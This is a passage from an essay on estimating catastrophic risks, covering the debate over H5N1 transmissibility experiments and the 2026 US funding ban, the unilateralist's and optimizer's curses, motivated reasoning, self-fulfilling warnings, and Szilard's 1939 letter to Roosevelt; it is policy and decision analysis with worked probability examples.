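Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's figure a prime candidate for the argument-failure formula, but they didn't calculate the result. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in Fouchier's figure and gives a 1% weight to the critics' lowest, 0.01% per laboratory-year:

0.99 × 3 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is about one in a million a year, some 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate. Multiplied by the critics' range of death tolls, it gives 17 to 1,600 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier's figure, multiplied by the highest of those tolls, gives about one expected death every 20 years.

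There is good reason to be wary of this result, because a flaw in Fouchier's argument wouldn't make his laboratory as risky as an average one. It would still have its airtight cabinets. With Klotz's guess for a rigorous laboratory, the critics' lowest figure falls to 0.001% and the mixture to one in 10 million. If the only flaw is that staff miss 5% of infections, the mixture is six times Fouchier's estimate. A 1% weight can therefore multiply his figure by 6 to 30,000, depending on what the reader thinks might be wrong with it.

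Giving the 1% probability to Klotz and Sylvester's worst case instead would raise the result to about one in 14,000, even though that case depends on cattle. If there is a 1% chance that the risk is one in 10,000, that possibility alone contributes one in a million to the overall risk. Averaging the orders of magnitude would then understate the risk, because it would raise Fouchier's figure by only 16%. With either method, the reader has to decide whether the critics' figure deserves a 1% probability.

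A third estimate came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that won a $1.1 million contract to analyze the research's risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports Gryphon's range as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States causes a global pandemic. Klotz counted 15 laboratories affected by the American funding pause. Dividing Gryphon's range among them gives about one in 750,000 to one in 15,000 per laboratory per year. This is 15 to 75 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but even its lower end is more than 40,000 times Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years. The division is rough, because the laboratories did different kinds of work. Still, for a laboratory like Fouchier's,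 a figure near the lower end of Gryphon's range seems much easier to defend than his.

Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the range. They then multiply it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is done in the US, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

As Casagrande (2016) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Gryphon's main aim was to compare research on modified viruses with research on natural ones. A laboratory that gives up modified viruses may work on natural strains instead, and Gryphon estimated that an outbreak of a natural flu strain from a laboratory could kill 4 million to 80 million people. In that case, stopping the modified work would remove only part of the laboratory's risk. As an alternative to the modified work, Lipsitch and Inglesby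 wanted to fund other flu research, most of which carries little or no risk of a pandemic.

### Benefits and safer methods

Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, which is a risk of roughly 3% a year. Even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory increases that risk by only 0.3% to 3% in relative terms. But the added risk is worth accepting only if the experiments make natural pandemics less likely or less deadly by enough to outweigh it.

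Supporters say the experiments help officials spot dangerous strains by showing which genetic changes to watch for. Their best example is a 2013 H5N1 outbreak in Cambodia that infected 26 people and killed 14. The CDC sent a team, which found some of the changes known from the experiments, and the World Health Organization coordinated the development of a candidate vaccine. Adam and colleagues report that people thought the quick response had brought a vaccine at least a month closer. It later turned out that the virus had not spread between people. Adam and colleagues add that nobody can prove whether the response prevented a pandemic, and that a matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to produce, which is too long to affect the peak of an epidemic.

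The warning signs are also unreliable, because a change that makes one strain more transmissible may do nothing in another. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the changes that experts associate with danger, so officials who relied on that change as a warning would have worried about the wrong viruses. When Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014, nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic.

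Fouchier's argument about ferrets lowers the estimated benefit of the experiments as well as the risk. If ferret-adapted viruses are mostly harmless to people, an escape matters less, but finding the same genetic changes in a wild virus is also a weaker warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed, as an illustration, that one in four of these viruses would be dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high, and at least three in four warnings would be false alarms. They also noted that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Fouchier's defence was that researchers can learn general principles from animal models, as they do from mice in immunology, provided they check the results before applying them to humans. That is reasonable for basic science, but it doesn't support the claim that the results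 already help officials choose which outbreaks to worry about.

The case for the experiments depends partly on whether safer research could provide the same benefits. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for research on human subjects, which allows an experiment that endangers life only if no safer method can provide its benefits. Because money and staff are limited, Lipsitch and Inglesby would compare two whole programmes of flu research, one that includes the dangerous experiments and one that spends the same money on other things. Adam and colleagues suggest better diagnostic capacity, stocks of antiviral drugs and protective equipment, and research on how flu viruses evolve. *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research*, by a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists task force,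 recommends using stand-ins for dangerous pathogens, or experiments that remove abilities from them, wherever feasible.

Making such a virus was necessary for one result, proof beyond doubt that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept this, but saw no sign that the proof had changed policy, since some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine. More than a decade after the experiments, the US Government Accountability Office found in *High Risk Research* (2026) that such research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there was no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines.

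### The 2026 funding ban

The American funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted criteria for deciding which projects to fund, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a stricter policy. The administration released that policy on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as a more harmful or more transmissible pathogen (United States Government, 2026).

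An independent body must review work that only might have such an outcome before it can get federal money. Such work remains on hold at the National Institutes of Health until the agency has its own rules, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

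The policy has no numerical limit on risk. An outcome counts as a potential one if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The listed outcomes concern what the experiment produces, not whether the pathogen escapes, so a laboratory can't avoid the ban by showing that its containment is excellent. The decision therefore depends less on estimates like Fouchier's, which is an advantage given how unreliable they proved. But the ban also departs from what Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for in 2014. They thought the risks of experiments that make bird flu more transmissible clearly outweighed the benefits, but they wanted quantitative assessments of the other paused work and did not favour permanently ending all of it. The ban is also open to Fouchier's 2015 objection that many of the safety and security concerns apply equally to natural pathogens, and are not valid grounds for shutting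 down one line of research.

A more practical weakness is that the ban covers only federal money. The policy states that stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. The ban could increase the risk if it pushed experiments into private or foreign laboratories with less experience. This is hard to predict, because many researchers may drop the work altogether after losing their largest funder.

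The policy also relies on scientists to classify their own projects. Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must certify in writing whether the work meets the definition. Funding agencies check these statements, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those that say the work does not meet it. But a researcher who believed, as Fouchier did, that ferret-adapted viruses would spread poorly among people could sincerely report that a project posed no serious danger to society.

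## Why those who choose to act are more likely to be mistaken

Scientists who think a flu experiment is too dangerous usually don't do it, so most of the people who do it think the danger is small. They may be right, but if the experiment is too dangerous, the people who go ahead are the ones who underestimated the danger. A planner who compares many projects and picks the one that looks best faces a similar problem, because a project can look best through an error in its favour. Both effects can occur even when everyone is careful and honest, though money, status and loyalty can make them worse.

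### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. In 1859, for instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, which had almost none. The landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published their findings, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Four governments are thought to have had the same information and kept it secret.

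Suppose that everyone involved wants only the common good. The act has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus an independent random error. Each person acts if their own estimate is positive. If V is negative, one person acts wrongly with probability 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The probability that at least one of N people acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each person able to take it estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. If people act whenever their estimate is positive, one person alone has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With five people, the chance that at least one of them acts is 58%.

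| People able to act | Act worth −2 happens | Act worth −1 happens | Act worth +1 happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |

This is the unilateralist's curse. The last column shows that extra people do some good, since one person alone would miss 16% of the acts worth +1. But this benefit soon runs out, while the harm keeps growing. If half of all possible acts are worth +1 and half −1, the average gain per possible act is 0.34 when one person can act, 0.21 when five can and 0.02 when twenty can. The share of acts taken that are good falls from 84% with one person to 51% with twenty.

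This happens only if the errors are at least partly independent. People who read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories will share some mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared by all five people, the chance that somebody does the act worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an act. Five people who each hold a veto have a 58% chance of wrongly stopping an act worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The curse is therefore not a general argument for caution, since requiring unanimous approval may block too many worthwhile protective projects.

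### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in these situations should become less willing to act or block on their own judgment, just enough that the group would no longer act or block too often if everyone did the same. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest three ways to follow it: pooling information, adjusting one's own estimate, or letting the group decide.

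For five people with the same errors as before, the options compare as follows:

| How the five decide | Act worth −1 happens | Act worth +1 happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, picked in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone follows the average of the five estimates | 1% | 99% |

Pooling the estimates works best, but it isn't always possible. The people may not know about each other, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when scientists discover how to make a virus spread through the air and have to decide whether to publish.

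People who can't talk to each other can still adjust their estimates. The idea comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders therefore work out what the item would be worth if their estimate were the highest, and bid less. Suppose the values of possible acts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that an act worth −1 happens from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

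Letting the group decide doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

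Deciding who should get a vote is harder. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes everyone who considered the work years ago, thought it a bad idea and never acquired the skills. It also excludes the people the act would affect. But outsiders may lack information needed to judge the act, and insiders may not be able to share it safely.

### What the silence of others reveals

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but points out that it applies only to people who don't ask why nobody else has acted. The argument adapts the jury model in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a conviction must be unanimous, any one juror can prevent it, just as any one scientist can publish.

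Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and that acting wrongly and holding back wrongly are equally costly. Each of n people privately gets a hint, which is right with probability p. Now take someone whose hint is favourable. If anybody else acts, this person's choice makes no difference, so they should decide as though nobody else will. If the others all follow their own hints, their failure to act means that all n − 1 of those hints were unfavourable. The one favourable hint cancels one of these, which leaves n − 2 against the act:

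P(good | nobody else acts) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

Suppose several people can each launch a project that is equally likely to help or harm, and each gets an independent hint about which it will do. A person whose hint favors the project changes the outcome by acting only if nobody else acts. If the others follow their hints, that means all of their hints were unfavorable. When hints are right 75% of the time, the probability that the project is beneficial in that case is 25% with three people and 3.6% with five. So the person should hold back, even without having heard from any of the others.

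But the others can reason in the same way. If they would all hold back whatever their hints, their inaction is no evidence about the act, and the person's favourable hint again means the act is 75% likely to be good. The person should then act after all, but so should everyone else with a favourable hint, which brings back the original problem.

The reasoning comes to rest only if people act on a favourable hint *some of the time*. Let r be the probability that they do. In equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the silence of the others must exactly offset the favourable hint:

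(p / (1 − p)) × [(1 − p r) / (1 − (1 − p) r)]^(n − 1) = 1

The fraction in square brackets compares how likely one other person is to stay silent when the act is good and when it is bad. For 15 people and hints that are right 75% of the time, r is about 15%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had already noted in *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, that acting only sometimes could be the best policy.

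| How 15 people decide | Bad act happens | Good act happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own hint | 99% | almost 100% |
| Equilibrium | 43% | 82% |
| One person, picked in advance, decides | 25% | 75% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 98% |

If people are rational, the chance of a harmful act therefore levels off at about 42% as their number grows, rather than approaching 100%. But counting both kinds of mistake, the 15 rational people are still wrong 30% of the time, while any one of them deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy such people can all share is an equilibrium, but remarked that they might do even better with different roles.

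More caution prevents bad acts, but it also prevents good ones. If people want to be 70% sure before they act, because a bad act would do more harm than a good one would do good, a very large group does only 12% of the bad acts but misses 69% of the good ones.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found some evidence that real people reason like this. When a conviction had to be unanimous, many subjects voted for the equivalent of "guilty" even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, objected that some subjects may simply have wanted to avoid deciding the outcome.

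Esponda and Vespa tested this reasoning in an experiment. A subject and two computers voted on whether a hidden ball was red or blue, and the subject won $2 if the majority was right. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability that the subject knew. The subject's vote therefore mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so voting blue was always best. Without feedback, 79% of subjects failed to vote this way even after several rounds, and with detailed feedback 50% still failed. When other subjects could see the computers' votes before casting their own, only 22% failed to vote blue when it mattered. Esponda and Vespa then hid the votes from those who had succeeded, and 79% of them failed.

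People learn much more from a disagreement they can see than from one they have to infer. A scientist who knows that four colleagues decided against an experiment will probably take that into account, but one who doesn't know what they decided probably won't work it out from the fact that nobody has done the experiment. The simple version of the curse therefore probably describes people working separately better than the equilibrium does.

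### The historical record of acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal adherence to the principle of conformity might not have made the past better, since important progress often came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, which they called "embarrassing for our argumentation".

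*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the concession further. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Semmelweis, Petrov and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It argues that dissenters already face social pressure, punishment and loss of funding, so another rule in favour of conformity would only slow progress. It adds that people already know to be careful with obviously dangerous acts, such as sharing weapons technology.

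A list of heroes is weak evidence, because people remember those who turned out to be right. Some of the examples also have little to do with the model. Semmelweis could test hand-washing in one hospital, and the staff could easily have stopped if he had been wrong, whereas Austin could not undo the release of his rabbits. Petrov faced the opposite kind of choice, because he reported the alarm as a malfunction when passing it on as real might have led to a Soviet attack. But the point about existing pressures is good, and Bostrom and colleagues accept it. If scholars used to be far too deferential, the curse may have accidentally brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

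Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that past mavericks may simply have been lucky. Most were in effect betting on the benefits of science and innovation, so a single piece of good luck could have made nearly all of them look wise. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and that deference remains, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists have become less deferential because prizes now go to whoever is original and first.

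Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks institutions already deal with the problem in most areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will catch a bad one. Most entrepreneurs are too optimistic, but society gains from the few who succeed and the failures do it little harm. The exceptions he sees are rare but extreme harms, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. The flu experiments are his example of the first. When critics challenged them, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. These checks had worked for ordinary research but had never had to handle a possible pandemic.

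Asking whether others can check an act before it does harm, or undo it afterwards, seems the most useful way to decide when the unilateralist's curse matters. If they can do either, letting optimists try things is usually fine. Projects meant to prevent catastrophes often allow neither, so Galileo's example is a poor guide to them.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner choosing alone from a list of projects has a similar problem. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the "optimizer's curse" in 2006, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

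*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a simple case. Three projects each have a true value of 0, and the planner's estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average. The planner chooses that project, expecting 0.85, and gets 0. With 30 projects, the average disappointment is about 2. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because the planner picks the one with the most favourable error.

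Real projects do differ, so a high estimate is also some evidence of a good project. To correct the estimate, a planner has to know how much of the variation between estimates reflects real differences. Suppose true values are normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation s, and that estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation t. The estimates then have a variance of s² + t², of which only s² comes from the projects themselves. By Bayes' theorem, a project with estimate e has an expected true value of

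m + (s² / (s² + t²)) × (e − m)

Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while errors have a standard deviation of 2. Differences in true value then account for a fifth of the variance in the estimates, so a project with an estimate of +2 has a corrected value of 0.4. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of s²t² / (s² + t²) = 0.8, or a standard deviation of about 0.89. Zero is 0.45 standard deviations below the corrected value, so the project has a 33% chance of doing harm.

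| Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value of an estimate of +2 | Chance that the project is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 45% |

If a planner compared ten such projects, each with an error of 2, the highest estimate would average 3.4, but the project chosen would deliver only 0.7 on average. Choosing the highest estimate is still right when all the estimates are equally reliable, but the planner should expect much less than the estimate. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can change the choice. An estimate of +3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of +1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. Speculative projects therefore tend to look too good next to well-understood ones. The correction also raises negative estimates, and a project with an estimate of −2 and an error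 of 2 has a 33% chance of being beneficial.

In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their figures for the expected disappointment after finding an error in their simulation. The expected disappointment was still smaller when the projects' true values were further apart, because errors are then less likely to change which project looks best.

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the planner should get m and s. Outside estimates can help, but the corrected value depends heavily on them. If the average project of this kind is worth −0.5 instead of 0, the corrected value of the project estimated at +2 is exactly 0, and it is as likely to do harm as good. The normal distribution may also be wrong. If a few projects are enormously valuable or harmful, the formula will shrink their estimates too much. Planners who underestimate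 their own errors will correct too little. In the table, a planner who believes the error is 1 when it is really 2 will put the chance of harm at 8% instead of 33%.

People also choose which danger to work on, often because it looked the biggest, so they tend to overestimate the baseline risk as well. Suppose that dangers of some kind typically have a probability of one in 100,000, that the true probabilities and the errors in estimating them each have a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude, and that someone estimates a particular danger at one in 1,000. Applying the formula to the orders of magnitude gives a median of one in 10,000. The average probability, which is what matters for expected value, is higher, at about one in 2,700, because the true probability might be far above the median. This is still about a third of the original estimate, so the correction is a poor reason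 to ignore the danger.

### Motivated reasoning

So far the errors have been as likely to go one way as the other. But many people have something to gain from a particular answer. *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* argues that people who make a living from a danger need it to continue, since without it they would lose their jobs and audience. The essay offers no data and admits that the argument would be silly if an asteroid were about to hit the Earth.

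The same incentive affects people who dismiss a danger. A virologist may lose a laboratory if the experiments turn out to be too risky, a company may lose a product, and a commentator who has mocked the warnings for ten years may be embarrassed. People who run protective projects gain if others think the danger is large and if others think the project is safe, and both beliefs favour going ahead.

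Even a modest bias makes mistaken action more likely. If everybody overestimates an act worth −1 by half a standard deviation on average, the chance that one person wrongly does it rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does rises from 58% to 84%. Pooling estimates removes less of this error because everyone shares the bias. When five people act on their average estimate, the bias raises their chance of wrongly acting from 1% to 13%.

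The medical trials give one indication of how large the bias is in practice. The share in which the new treatment came out ahead was 18 percentage points higher when a company paid. That gap is probably an upper limit on the effect of motivated reasoning, because companies may also test more promising drugs, compare them with weaker ones or leave bad results unpublished. The flu dispute shows how much room scarce data can leave for bias. Most of the gap between the two sides came from a few round numbers that Fouchier chose, and he had a laboratory to defend. But his critics had also taken a public position, and a sincere scientist with no stake could have chosen similar numbers. For catastrophes, there is rarely a result that would show which side's interests had distorted its estimate more.

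Some of what looks like motivated reasoning is a selection effect. Suppose that people's estimates of a danger are normally distributed and that the most worried tenth go to work on it. Their average estimate will be about 1.75 standard deviations above the population average, even if none of them distorts the evidence. The results of a survey of specialists in a danger therefore partly reflect who chose to specialise in it. People who think a technology is safe are likewise more willing to build it, so a survey of its developers will tend to produce lower estimates of the danger.

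An assurance that a project is safe is weaker evidence when it comes from someone with an interest in the project, but it isn't worthless. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent reviewer might call it safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't, so a favourable review raises the chance that it is safe to 82%. An employee whose salary depends on the project might call it safe 99% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, so the employee's approval raises that chance only to 62%. But if the employee calls the project dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 98%, compared with 89% if the reviewer does. The most informative judgments therefore often come from people who would lose by making them, such as a virologist who gives up an experiment or a campaigner who says that the danger has shrunk.

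## When a warning changes the risk it describes

People act on the estimates they read, so publishing an estimate can change the risk. For example, a campaigner who announces that a danger has shrunk may be right at the time, but people may then relax their precautions, which makes the danger grow again. A warning is self-fulfilling if giving it makes the danger more likely, and self-defeating if giving it makes the danger less likely. Anyone who warns of a catastrophe hopes the warning will be self-defeating, and the project has backfired if it is self-fulfilling instead.

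In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932. Some depositors hear a rumour that it can't pay them and queue to withdraw their money. The queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank really can't pay. In Merton's example of war, two governments believe war between them is inevitable, so they arm against each other. Each regards its own moves as defensive, but the arms help cause the war. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

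Merton was right in 1948 that predictions changed outcomes only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. But in 2022 NASA altered a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth might now lead people to deflect it.

A bank can also fail because it was already insolvent, and then the frightened depositors were right. To distinguish this from a self-fulfilling run, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks what would have happened if people had believed something else. For example, if police attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd fights back, the test is whether the crowd would have gone home peacefully if the police had waited. Biggs adds that people whose beliefs caused the outcome misread what happened. The depositors think the bank was already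 failing, and the police think the crowd was already violent. So someone whose warnings keep coming true may have good judgment or may be causing the trouble.

### The forecast that stays true

A public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who were studying prices, and Herbert Simon, who was studying elections, showed this in 1954. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts couldn't be accurate. The difficulty is that if a forecaster allows for the reaction, people will then react to the corrected forecast, and the corrections could go on forever.

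Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the proof in *Performative Prediction* (2023). If a is the announced probability of an event and R(a) is its probability after people have reacted, the forecast is accurate when R(a) = a, meaning that a is a fixed point of R. At least one accurate forecast exists if a small change in the announcement never makes the resulting probability jump. That probability can't be lower than an announcement of 0% or higher than an announcement of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point from 0% to 100%. Simon made the same point with a drawing of a square, in which nobody can draw a line from the left side to the right side without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

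For example, suppose that

risk = 10% + k × announced risk

where k is negative if a warning makes people more careful and positive if it makes them behave more dangerously. Setting the risk equal to the announced risk gives

accurate forecast = 10% / (1 − k)

If k is −1, the accurate forecast is 5%, and if k is 0.5, it is 20%.

| Announced risk | Resulting risk if k = −1 | Resulting risk if k = 0.5 |
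|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | **5%** | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 15% |
| 20% | 0% | **20%** |
| 40% | 0% | 30% |

A forecaster who doesn't know k could try to find the accurate forecast by trial and error. With k at 0.5, announcing 10% produces a risk of 15%, announcing 15% produces 17.5%, and each further correction halves the remaining error. With k at −1, the forecasts alternate between 10% and 0% forever, although announcing their average, 5%, would be accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general result for computer models, in which repeated correction converges if the outcomes react weakly enough to the forecasts. Trial and error is little help, however, with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

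Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once it is announced. Suppose a government evacuates a city whenever the announced chance of mass deaths is 5% or more, and that evacuation cuts the chance from 10% to 2%. Any announcement below 5% leads to a risk of 10%, and any announcement of 5% or more leads to a risk of 2%, so every possible announcement is wrong. Governments often make all-or-nothing decisions like this. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, there may be no correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

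Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to work it out. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how everyone will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Among trackers, belief in a forecast may be enough to make it come true. "The bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would then each be accurate if people believed it, so a forecast's accuracy is not evidence that it was harmless.

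Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. A common method scores each forecast by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. With k at −1, the accurate forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. Announcing 10% scores better, at 0.01, because it prevents the catastrophe. But if k is 2 and the risk can't exceed 100%, a forecaster can get a perfect score by announcing that disaster is certain, which makes it certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every scoring rule of this kind sometimes gives its best score to an inaccurate forecast.

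The case where k is −1 also shows why campaigners are tempted to exaggerate. Announcing the accurate 5% leaves a 5% risk, while announcing 10% removes the danger. But if people notice the exaggeration, they may start to halve the figures they hear, and announcing 10% will then leave a 5% risk. Campaigners can avoid choosing between honesty and effectiveness by giving conditional estimates, which can be true whatever people then do. For example, they could say that the risk is 10% if nobody acts and 1% if people take certain precautions.

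Saying nothing is also different from announcing a risk of zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which each forecast pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. If the true probability is 20% and the forecast pulls it halfway, the risk is 10% plus half the announced risk, as in the right-hand column of the table. Announcing zero lowers the risk to 10%, but silence here leaves it at 20%. Compared with silence, an accurate forecast of 20% does no harm, while an announcement of 40% raises the risk to 30%. To decide whether a warning made things worse, we have to know what people would have believed without it.

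### Why a warning that worked looks false

In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city is about to fall. They repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry. His problem is now called the preparedness paradox. When precautions work, people see how little damage there was and conclude that the precautions were unnecessary.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that a danger is real. If it is real, disaster has a 50% chance of striking without precautions and a 5% chance with them. If it isn't real, nothing will happen either way. People take the precautions and no disaster follows. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the danger was real is now

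(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 48.7%

so the quiet outcome is hardly any evidence against the warning. Someone who forgot about the precautions would put 0.5 in place of 0.95 and get 33%.

When people act on a warning and little goes wrong, the outcome isn't evidence for or against the warning, although those who gave it often treat it as support. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong. Critics called the work a waste and pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems. Results from places that took fewer precautions are the right kind of evidence, but these aren't conclusive, because those countries used much of the same software, which engineers elsewhere had already repaired.

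The paradox also distorts the records people use for outside estimates. A forecaster might correctly give each of 100 dangers a 10% chance of ending in disaster if nobody acts. If the warnings lead people to cut each risk to 1%, about one disaster will happen instead of ten, and the forecaster will look like an alarmist. A critic who counts the failed predictions of past campaigners should therefore check how many of those predictions described what would happen if nobody acted, and whether anybody did.

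### The letter to Roosevelt

German chemists reported the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. He drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. Roosevelt received it in October and responded by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The United States had the bomb less than six years later.

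Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Its army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, but Allied intelligence officers discovered this only in late 1944. By then the American project was too far advanced for most people in it to think of stopping. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Fear of a German bomb had helped to produce an American one, which the United States used on Japan, although Japan had played no part in the original argument for building it.

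Szilard's letter warning of a German bomb, which Einstein signed, may have brought forward a different event, the first use of nuclear weapons by anyone. A planner who had estimated only the chance of a German bomb would have missed that risk. The warning wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because Germany never built the bomb Szilard predicted. The German army had also begun its own research before Einstein signed the letter.

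The letter also may not have changed much. The committee moved slowly and had little money, and a full-scale American effort to build a bomb didn't begin for about three years. The stronger push came from British scientists, who concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. The American committee's chairman locked their report in his safe. Without the letter, the Americans would probably still have heard from the British and might have had the bomb at about the same time.

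The secrecy that followed also served as a warning. Szilard had urged physicists to stop publishing on fission so that Germany wouldn't learn from them. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Stalin had other sources, including spies, so this letter may not have made much difference either. But rivals can notice when a planner keeps quiet to avoid alarming them.

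### Whether warnings about AI sped it up

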